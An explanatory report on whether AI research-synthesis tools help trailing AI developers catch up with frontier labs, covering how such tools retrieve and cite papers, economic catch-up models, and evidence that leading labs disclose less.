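# AI research-synthesis tools, reduced publication by frontier labs, and catch-up by trailing AI developers

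## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Research-synthesis tools are AI systems that search for papers, read them and write an answer or report with citations. Google added such a tool to its chatbot in December 2024, and OpenAI did the same in February 2025. Several research institutes and small companies offer tools that search only academic work. Over the same years, the leading AI companies have disclosed less about how they build their models.

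Some people see a connection between the two trends. The open literature, meaning the papers, preprints, technical reports and code that anyone can read, still holds much of what a developer needs to build a strong model. A tool that digests it in minutes might therefore help trailing developers most. Universities, smaller firms and foreign companies would then close in on the leaders, who would have less time to make a model safe before a rival overtook them. No study has tested the whole claim, and any of its several steps could fail while the others hold.

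### How a research-synthesis tool works

A researcher might ask a research-synthesis tool which methods cut the memory that a language model needs to process long documents. The tool first turns the question into searches. In Ai2 Scholar QA, a free tool from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a language model writes one version of the question for a keyword search and another for a search by meaning. The model also picks out any limits on year, venue or field (Singh, Chang and colleagues, *Ai2 Scholar QA*, 2025).

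Then the tool retrieves papers. A keyword search finds papers that use the researcher's words. A search by meaning can also find a paper on "cache compression" that never uses the words "long documents", but the tool's builders must prepare the literature in advance. To build OpenScholar, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) split 45 million open-access papers into about 234 million passages of 250 words each. For each passage they computed an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. OpenScholar computes an embedding for each question it receives and retrieves the 100 passages with the closest embeddings. It adds the ten most cited papers for each of several keywords and ten results from a web search of academic sites.

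Embeddings are quick to compare but crude, because the system computes them for the passages before anyone asks the question. So a second model, the reranker, takes the question together with each candidate passage and scores the passage's relevance. Scholar QA gathers up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts and keeps the best 50. OpenScholar keeps at most three passages from any one paper and gives extra weight to citation counts, which favours work that is already well known.

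Scholar QA extracts the exact quotes relevant to the question, sorts them into an outline of themes, and writes the report one section at a time. If no quote fits a section, the language model writes from what it learned in training and labels the text accordingly. OpenScholar's model instead writes a draft and then up to three comments on it, such as noting that the answer lacks results on some type of task. If a comment calls for more material, the tool searches again. The model then revises the draft.

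In the last step, OpenScholar's model checks the answer for claims that need support and adds missing references. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a simpler safeguard against invented papers. Each retrieved passage has an identifier. The model may cite a passage only by its identifier, which ordinary code then replaces with the full reference. This makes an identifier that matches no passage immediately obvious. But it does not verify that a real paper supports the sentence citing it, which Tay considers the harder problem.

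Asai and colleagues write the core of the procedure as

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

where x is the question, D the store of documents, R the retriever that picks passages from it, and G the language model that turns question and passages into an answer y with citations C. The D matters a great deal for the claim about catch-up. A tool of this kind can retrieve only what someone has made public, so a method that a company keeps to itself stays out of reach however good the model is.

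A research-synthesis tool must also do more than find the right papers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes retrieval from synthesis and lists what a trustworthy synthesis should keep separate, including what researchers observed, what they only conjecture, which results others have reproduced, and what the tool concluded by itself. A group deciding which training method to spend its money on would care about all of these distinctions.

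### The main tools

General "deep research" agents search the open web and choose their next step as they go. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces such an agent to three actions: search, fetch a page, and stop. The agent repeats the first two until it has a pool of evidence to write from. Google launched Gemini Deep Research on 11 December 2024. According to Citron's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (2024), the agent drafts a research plan for the user to revise or approve, then spends a few minutes searching, reading, and starting new searches based on what it finds. A year later, Google let outside developers build the agent into their own products, as Haas and Basu Mallick announced in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (2025).

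OpenAI's deep research followed on 2 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained the underlying model on hard browsing tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the model learned to plan a search and to backtrack. A report took 5 to 30 minutes. OpenAI warned at launch that the agent sometimes invented facts and could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour.

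Academic tools search collections of papers instead. Elicit is one of the oldest. Tay notes that OpenAI listed it in December 2021 among the first partner applications using GPT-3. It began inside Ought, a non-profit research organisation, and later became an independent company. By its own count, Elicit now searches 138 million papers. OpenScholar, from the University of Washington, Ai2 and others, appeared in November 2024. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar led to Scholar QA, released in 2025, and then to the report writer in Asta, a larger set of research agents that Ai2 launched on 26 August 2025. In its first nine weeks, Scholar QA cost about 50 cents per answer, and a full report took two and a half minutes on average.

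The general companies have since also moved towards academic work. On 1 December 2026, *Google Antigravity*, by Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, presented two additions to Google's Antigravity agent software, one for assembling datasets from the literature and one for verifying citations.

Absorption means turning a published result into something one's own group can build and use. Reading is the first part of it, and a cited report is still some way from a working method. At launch, Ai2's Asta tool could find and summarise papers and, for selected partners, analyse data, but *Asta* (2025) listed replicating published experiments as a future skill.

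### Leading and trailing developers at the end of 2026

A leading developer, or frontier lab, is a company whose models are at or near the highest measured capability at a given date. In late 2026 these are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though their order varies by evaluator. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60.

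Google held the top three places that same month on Arena, a website where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, and Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

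A trailing developer is any group that builds AI models below that level, and the term covers groups with little in common.

- Universities and non-profit institutes mostly train small models, often starting from someone else's. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, for example, built a research agent at Ai2 and three universities on top of a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- Smaller firms have products to sell, few researchers, and little money for large training runs.
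- Meta is a large firm that has fallen behind. It came fourth on Arena in November, but in October none of its models was among the first six on the Intelligence Index, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported.
- The main Chinese companies are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. None had a model in Arena's overall top 20 in late November; the best placed, Moonshot's Kimi K3, stood 22nd.

Much of the difference between these groups is in compute, the processing power used to run experiments, train models and serve them to users. OpenAI, for example, called deep research "very compute intensive" at launch and limited Pro subscribers to 100 queries a month.

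Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Asai and colleagues, for example, had Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), generate answers to scientific questions, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those answers. Distillation gives a trailing developer some of the stronger model's behaviour without any explanation of how the model's developer produced it.

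An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 in July 2026, along with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure. So a trailing developer can also contribute a lot to what other trailing developers read.

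The capability gap is the distance between a follower's best model and the leader's, measured in index points or in months. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, a gap of 12 points. The model-hosting platform Hugging Face put leading open models 2 to 5 months behind closed models with similar scores, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The gap can grow in points while staying at three months if the leader starts improving faster.

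### The five links

The claim about catch-up holds only if each of five statements holds. Each has a rival.

| Link | The claim | The rival claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leading developers publish less of what they know. | Leaders hold back commercial detail but still disclose most of the ideas that matter. |
| 2 | Much useful knowledge is still public. | The methods that now separate leaders from followers are the very ones that leaders keep secret. |
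| 3 | Research-synthesis tools speed the absorption of public knowledge. | Reading was never the slow part; engineering and experiments are. |
| 4 | Followers gain more from the tools than leaders do. | Leaders have the same tools, more compute to test what the tools find, and private results to search as well. |
| 5 | A smaller lead reduces the leaders' safety margins. | Law, customers and a company's own convictions decide how much it spends on safety, whatever its lead. |

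The first two links are in tension. When a leader publishes a method, it creates a spillover, which is knowledge that one developer paid for and another obtains without paying the full cost. Secrecy shrinks the spillover by lengthening the publication delay, the time between a developer's discovery of a method and its public description. The delay is infinite if the method is never described. If leaders withheld everything and nobody else published anything useful, the tools would have only old papers to work on. The claim therefore requires that leaders publish less, but that earlier papers and other developers' releases still let a follower close most of the gap.

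Doubts about absorption arise partly because summaries leave things out. MIDAS's *Literature Review with AI*, a guide for researchers at the University of Michigan, warns that AI summaries tend to keep a paper's headline finding but drop its limitations, the conditions under which its method fails, and the reasons behind the authors' choices. Anyone trying to rebuild a training method would want those missing details.

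If a tool saves the leader and the follower one month each, both reach the next level of capability a month sooner and the gap between them stays the same. The argument that followers gain more assumes that a leader has already discovered or tested most of what is in the open literature, and so learns little from a fast digest of it. That seems plausible for old methods, but it is less obvious for the many new papers, where a leader with spare compute could try ten ideas while a university tries one.

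The safety margin in the last link is the time and resources a leading developer can spend making a model safe before a rival overtakes it. A company six months ahead could delay a release by nearly six months for testing and repair and still be first. If its lead shrank to two months, it could delay by less than two months. The company might not use the time for safety work, however long its lead.

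All five links must hold, so moderate confidence in each justifies rather little confidence in the whole chain. Someone who gives each link an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33 percent chance.

The argument's weakest step also depends on the kind of follower. A university may read much faster with these tools and still lack the compute to threaten anyone's lead, in which case the argument would fail at the step about the safety margin. Smaller firms have the fewest people to do the reading, so they may gain most per researcher, but many of them also lack compute. Meta could always afford to pay people to read papers, so the tools probably change less there. The claim would matter most for the Chinese companies, several of which can train large models and are close enough behind for a few months to make a difference. They are also the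 hardest case to interpret, because they can learn from one another's open-weight releases and from distillation, and a narrowing gap would look much the same whether these or the tools had caused it.

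## Economic models of catching up from published knowledge

Economists were modelling how followers take up new techniques long before anyone applied the question to AI. Their models show which quantities matter in judging whether research-synthesis tools help trailing developers catch up, and simple arithmetic gives a rough sense of how much each one matters. The models cannot settle whether the tools actually help.

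### The Nelson-Phelps model

The standard model has its roots in farming. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt new methods earlier than their neighbours. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, suggested that schooling helped these farmers understand the technical journals and tell promising ideas from poor ones. A farmer who got less out of the journals was prudent to wait until someone else had made the new method pay. (They conceded that some of the correlation might just reflect educated farmers coming from prosperous families.)

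Nelson and Phelps compared two levels of technology. T is the level that producers would reach if every new technique spread instantly, and A is the level they have reached in practice. For AI, T can stand for the leading developer's level and A for a follower's. The follower improves at the rate

dA/dt = c(T − A)

where c is the speed of absorption. The further behind the follower is, the more there is to copy, and the faster it improves. If c is 2 per year and the leader stands still, the follower closes about 86 percent of any gap within a year.

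Of course, the leader does not stand still. Suppose T grows exponentially at rate g. A follower that starts far behind grows faster than the leader at first, slows down as the gap narrows, and ends up growing at the rate g as well. At that point dA/dt equals gA, so gA = c(T − A), which rearranges to

A/T = c/(c + g)

With c = 2 and g = 0.5, the follower settles at 80 percent of the leader's level. Raising c to 3 increases this to 86 percent. The follower never fully catches up while the leader keeps improving, however large c is. If the tool that raised c to 3 also doubled g to 1, the follower would fall to 75 percent.

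So faster absorption raises the follower's long-run level but not its long-run growth rate. The gain is larger in a fast-moving field. A 10 percent increase in c raises the follower's long-run level by about 2 percent when g is 0.5, and by about 5 percent when g is 2. Nelson and Phelps drew the same conclusion about education, which in their model is more valuable when technology advances faster.

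They also called their models "excessively simple", and two of the simplifications matter a lot for AI. T rises by itself, so the leader never decides how much to reveal. And c is a single number, although it covers everything from finding a paper to training a model.

### The lag in months

Growth in measured AI capability has recently looked more linear than exponential. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It is therefore reasonable to let T rise by g points a year.

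The publication delay also needs a place in the model. Nelson and Phelps had a simpler model too, in which practice trails theory by a fixed time, and they suggested that someone might usefully combine the two. One way to do so is to let the follower see only what the leader had reached some time d ago:

dA/dt = c(T(t − d) − A)

Once the follower is moving at the leader's pace, c times the visible gap must equal g, so the visible gap is g/c. The leader has also gained g × d points that the follower cannot see yet. The whole gap is then g(d + 1/c) points. Dividing by the leader's speed turns it into time:

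lag = d + 1/c

In this model, the lag in months does not depend on the leader's speed, so the gap can grow in points while the lag stays the same. Epoch AI puts progress among non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. A follower seven months behind would trail by 3.5 points at that rate and by 8.2 points at the newer rate of about 14 points a year.

The term 1/c is the average time between a method's publication and its use in the follower's finished model. It is the sum of the average times taken by three successive stages. In the reading stage, the follower finds the relevant papers and decides which methods are worth trying. In the rebuilding stage, it experiments until a method works with its own code and data. It then trains a full model with the method.

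The durations in this table are illustrative, not measurements. The last column assumes a leader gaining 14 points a year.

| Case | Publication delay | Reading | Rebuilding | Training | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8.2 |
| Tool cuts reading to a quarter | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 6.25 | 7.3 |
| Same tool, six-month embargo | 7 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 12.25 | 14.3 |
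| Instant absorption, six-month embargo | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8.2 |

A tool that makes reading four times as fast cuts a seven-month lag by a little over three weeks. A six-month embargo, such as Google DeepMind reportedly places on some of its papers, delays the follower by eight times as much as the tool saves. Under that embargo, even a follower that absorbed a paper the moment it appeared would only get back to the original seven months.

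These results depend heavily on how the six months of absorption divide up. A small group with nobody to spare for the literature might spend three months on reading. The same fourfold speed-up would then cut its lag by a quarter, from 9 months to 6.75. A tool that also helped with rebuilding could save everyone more time, because halving that stage saves a month, more than the table's tool saves on reading.

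In practice, the gains would also be more uneven than the averages suggest. Suppose a follower starts a large training run every six months. Finishing the reading three weeks early helps only if it gets a method into an earlier run, which happens about one time in eight and saves six months. The average is still three weeks, but a follower could use an excellent tool for years and see the benefit in only one or two of its models.

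### Secret results and a faster leader

The example so far assumes that the leader eventually publishes everything. Suppose instead that 30 percent of the leader's 14-point annual gain rests on results it never publishes. A follower relying on papers alone then gains 9.8 points a year and falls another 4.2 points behind every year, so the lag never levels off. The three weeks saved by the tool were worth at most 0.9 points, which the follower loses in under three months.

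I would be a poor competitor, however, that relied on papers alone.

Followers also make their own discoveries, hire people from the leaders and train on outputs from the leaders' models. Suppose the follower obtains the hidden 30 percent of results in these ways, on average 18 months after the leader. The lag then settles again, at 10.3 months without the tool and 9.8 with it. The tool now saves only half a month because it speeds up learning only from published results.

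Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large the hidden share is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest to estimating it. The paper relates the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. The score rose from 30 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to 85 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. On the log-odds scale used in the analysis, this is a gain of 2.5, of which company-specific efficiency contributed 0.3, or about an eighth.

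That would make 30 percent look too high, but the estimate is only a rough guide. The company effect includes good data and skilled engineering as well as secrets, and it can include methods the company has published. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which have driven most of the progress since. Company-specific know-how mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

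The leader can also use the tools. Suppose they raise its rate of progress from 14 to 18 points a year and cut the follower's lag from 7 months to 6.25. The gap in points then widens from 8.2 to 9.4. With these lags, the gap in points widens whenever the leader speeds up by more than 12 percent.

Whether the follower has caught up in such a case depends on the purpose of the comparison. A customer comparing the two models would see the leader pull away, but the safety margin depends on the leader's lead time, which is now three weeks shorter.

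### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) give a reason to doubt the lag formula's assumption that any follower with a good tool gets the shorter reading time. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it commercially. In their account, this ability comes mostly from what the firm already knows, much of which it learns by doing its own research.

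In "Innovation and Learning: The Two Faces of R&D" (1989), Cohen and Levinthal argued that research gives a firm the ability to learn from others as well as new information. The standard view had been that research produces only new information, which rivals copy when it leaks out. In their model, a firm's stock of knowledge is its own results plus a fraction of what rivals and universities make available. That fraction rises with the firm's own research, so a firm that does no research cannot simply rely on what others publish.

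Cohen and Levinthal tested this with data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is harder to apply. Research managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant various sciences were to their industry. Each extra point for a basic science, such as physics, was associated with additional research spending of about 0.19 percent of sales. For an applied science, which is closer to what a firm needs, each extra point was associated with slightly lower spending. Computer science was classed as applied but followed the pattern of basic sciences more closely, perhaps because it was moving so fast that firms needed more researchers to keep up.

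This evidence is indirect, because it shows that firms spend as if research helped them learn, not how much faster they learned. But the mechanism is easy to recognise in machine learning. Suppose a research-synthesis tool returns ten promising methods, of which one is worth having, and each takes two weeks to test. A group that has trained many models might rule out seven on sight, and would then need two tests on average, or four weeks, to find the good one. A group without that experience would need five or six tests on average, or about eleven weeks, even if it read the report just as fast.

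The tools may replace absorptive capacity, or they may favour firms that already have it. Cohen and Levinthal allow for the first possibility. In the extreme case where anyone can assimilate outside knowledge without special expertise, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to absorb that knowledge. A tool that explains unfamiliar terms, compares methods and answers follow-up questions moves a field some way towards that extreme. It does some of the work of what they call a gatekeeper, an employee who follows outside research and translates it for colleagues.

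They also explain that a gatekeeper is not enough, because colleagues need enough background to use what the gatekeeper passes on. Much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm, and people pick it up only by working there, so hiring experts or consultants helps less than one might expect. A research-synthesis tool has a similar limitation. It can search millions of papers, but it has no access to the follower's code, data or notes on failed runs unless the follower supplies them.

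AI research-synthesis tools probably replace the expertise needed to read published research but are more useful to people with the expertise to reproduce it. If so, they do little to turn a weak group into a serious competitor. They do more for companies that already employ hundreds of experienced researchers, which include both the stronger trailing developers and the leaders.

Tools that make research easier to absorb could also give leading developers one more reason to withhold their results. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, innovators are better protected when their knowledge is hard to absorb, because rivals can make less use of what leaks out.

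Later growth economists built absorptive capacity into the catch-up model. In the original equation, a follower that is further behind catches up faster because it has more to copy. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, allow for a logistic version, which multiplies the rate of catching up by A/T. A follower at a tenth of the leader's level then absorbs at only a tenth of the original rate. If c is smaller than g, the follower falls behind for good. Data on countries from 1960 to 1995 supported the logistic version. Countries are not AI companies, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who can read the literature will converge.

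A follower can of course also innovate. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), write a country's growth as the sum of an innovation term and an imitation term:

growth = n(γ − 1) + m(T/A − 1)

Here n is the intensity of innovation, γ is the factor by which an innovation multiplies productivity, and m is the intensity of imitation. T/A − 1 is 1 for a follower at half the leader's level and 0.11 for one at nine-tenths, so the same increase in m adds only a ninth as much growth for the second. The followers closest to the frontier, whose progress would worry a leader most, therefore gain the least from better imitation and depend more on their own discoveries.

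### The access effect and the performance effect

The lag formula also assumes that a follower can use whatever it has understood. But training a large model takes compute, and followers usually have less of it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms both contributed. Such progress has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also benefits the developers with the largest budgets.

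Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) adds 10 points to an index. A leader with 100 times the follower's compute scores 50, and the follower scores 30. If both developers then adopt algorithms that are 100 times as efficient, the follower scores 50, the leader's old score, and the leader scores 70. Pilz and colleagues expect this pattern in general, with capabilities spreading while the largest investors keep reaching new ones first.

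A research-synthesis tool slightly narrows the gap between leader and follower when the follower uses it to learn a method the leader already uses. If the method is new to both, both advance.

The two effects come from an earlier paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which asked whether algorithms that need less data would erode the position of data-rich firms and found this only partly true. If all firms have the same algorithms, an improvement leaves their ranking unchanged, and in a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales, only the ranking matters. Large firms also earn more from the same improvement. A system that raises user engagement by 5 percent is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a million.

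Some methods are of little use to a small developer at all. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many efficiency gains in language models grow with scale. Developers at the compute frontier have seen gains in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers have seen algorithms improve at a rate closer to that of hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme version of this:

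capability = min(a, k) × k

where a is the quality of the algorithms and k the training compute. Take a leader with k = 100 and a follower with k = 10, both with a = 10. Their capabilities are 1,000 and 100. Now both read a paper that raises a to 100. The leader jumps to 10,000 and the follower stays at 100, because it lacks the compute to exploit the better algorithm.

Scale also makes rebuilding harder. A method that helps mainly at large scale can show little benefit in a small experiment, so a group with little compute may wrongly discard it even after testing it correctly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers the possibility that developers found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such methods. If so, followers with less compute might find others that suit them better.

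The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a developer could gain from reading alone. Over the period they studied, algorithmic progress shared across the field made compute about 7.5 times as effective, while the compute used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. A follower that absorbed every shared advance but added no compute would have fallen far behind.

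Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a leader's advantage in compute will matter less and less. Because returns to compute diminish, a leader that outspends everyone by a growing factor should eventually gain almost no advantage from the extra spending, and developers with small fixed budgets should approach the leader's performance. This has already happened in chess, where large computers still play better than small ones but a cheap phone can beat the world champion.

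A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that the conclusion depends on the measure. The gap eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test, but the gap keeps growing on a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute. For example, if the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's threefold, the leader gains about 5 points on the follower every year on an index that gives 10 points for each tenfold increase. Broad capability indexes seem to behave this way.

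These are long-run results, and even on a measure with an upper limit, the gap widens before it closes. They also assume that followers share in the field's algorithmic progress. Fogelson and colleagues note that secrecy could slow followers substantially, though the gap on measures with an upper limit still eventually closes as long as some progress remains public.

Some dangers arise once a model passes a certain level of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon. For these, the number of developers above that level matters more than how far the first is ahead of the second. Pilz and colleagues see the time between a leader's discovery of such a capability and its spread to others as the period in which to prepare defences. That period is about seven months for the follower in the table. A reading tool shortens it by three weeks, and a six-month embargo nearly doubles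 what is left.

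## Publication records: what leading developers still disclose

AI companies became secretive about their research fairly recently. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that for about a decade, large technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. The companies kept that promise for a long time. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large share of the algorithmic innovations behind language models. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu were less influential by many of the study's measures.

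ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the same research commercially valuable. Semafor reported that by early 2024, top AI firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

Outsiders cannot see the results that leading developers withhold, so they have to use what those developers and others release to judge whether the leaders are publishing less and how much useful knowledge is still public.

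### Disclosure about models

The broadest measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. A company earns one point, up to 100, for each piece of information it discloses, such as the size of its model or the sources of its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Their average was 40.7 points, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023.

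Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 points to 31 and that of the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74 percent of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that only 30 percent, seven of 23, did so in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

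The fall in the average probably overstates the change. The researchers revised the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. They also added four companies: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), the Grok developer xAI (14) and the image-generation company Midjourney (14). The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point drop. Scores were also unusually high in 2024 because the researchers had just begun asking companies for reports, which the companies used to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

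Some reductions in disclosure are evident without the scoring. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed how much compute and energy it had used for training, but it withheld both figures in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

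A more serious problem is that the index measures disclosure in general, while the claim about catch-up concerns published methods. Only 34 of the 100 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute. The rest cover the finished model and its use, including risk tests, usage policies and economic effects. A company could therefore publish all its training methods and still score badly.

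DeepSeek comes close to being such a company. It releases the weights of its models and describes their design and training in long technical reports. Yet it ranks just below OpenAI, which earns no points for basic information such as a model's size and architecture. An engineer at a trailing company would learn much more from DeepSeek's documents than from OpenAI's.

Companies nevertheless get some of their lowest scores on the indicators that matter most to a trailing developer. Wan and colleagues found that companies are most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney all score zero for basic model information. IBM is the only company that gives enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. It scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, but its models are not at the frontier,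 so it discloses little that a leader would want to protect.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also shows this trend, with no change of scoring to complicate the comparison. The report uses Epoch AI's list of notable models. Developers released 80 of the 95 models listed for 2025 without their training code, and 4 with open-source code. In 2020, they released training code about as often as they withheld it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration of several of their largest models.

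Withholding some of these figures achieves little, because outsiders can estimate training compute from a company's hardware or, failing that, from the model's benchmark scores. Training code is harder to do without, because it contains hundreds of small decisions that even authors who wanted to help would leave out of a paper.

### Papers by companies

Paper counts are a more direct measure of published methods than transparency scores. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024. But that figure covers all kinds of companies and AI papers, so leading developers could publish far less without changing it much.

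Industry contributed 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021, 19 from 2022 and only 6 from 2024, according to the AI Index. The timing fits companies publishing less after ChatGPT's release, but some of the decline may come from companies writing more of their papers with universities. The index must count those joint papers separately, because Google alone had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, more than the total credited to industry. The 2024 list may also change, since those papers have had the least time to collect citations.

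### Google DeepMind's embargo

The best-documented policy change at a leading developer took place at Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some generative AI papers that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months before publication.

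Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher at the lab as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and nearly all language models since, including OpenAI's, have used the design it describes.

DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the company said it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This was not a denial of the policy. However, the evidence for the policy is the testimony of seven people rather than a count of delayed papers, so its overall effect could be large or small.

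The embargo adds six months to the publication delay, after which anyone can read the paper. A paper that fails the vetting may never appear, in which case trailing developers have to rediscover the method or obtain it another way. If the vetting stops many papers, the policy sets trailing developers back more than the six-month figure suggests.

However, some of the research that DeepMind reportedly held back would not have helped a rival build a model. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the affected papers included some in which Google's own models performed worse and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such papers would be more useful to customers and safety researchers than to a competitor's engineers.

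Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, said the new rules marked the end of an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily. Iris.ai is building an AI engine for science, so Abildgaard, like anyone who makes a research-synthesis tool, has a commercial interest in other people's research staying public.

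Secrecy may also lead some of a company's researchers to leave. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks the movement of technical staff, studied 20,900 people at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Zeki's founder pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less appealing.

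The coincidence is weak evidence of a cause. The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mostly gave other reasons for the departures, such as cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the race. Still, a quarter of the people who left in the past year went to Anthropic, and an embargo on papers does not stop them from taking their knowledge with them.

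### What the leaders still publish

The leading companies have held back some kinds of information much more than others. They still tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks. OpenAI and Anthropic release a system card, a long account of a model's tests and safeguards, with each major model. Both also publish a good deal of safety research.

A system card contains a lot about how a model behaves but very little about how to build one. Wan and colleagues found that companies often describe even their tests of behaviour in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests, although a model trained on the questions can get a misleadingly high score.

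Incentives explain much of this pattern. California and the European Union now require companies to disclose information about the risks of frontier AI, while companies have strong commercial reasons to keep training methods secret. The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

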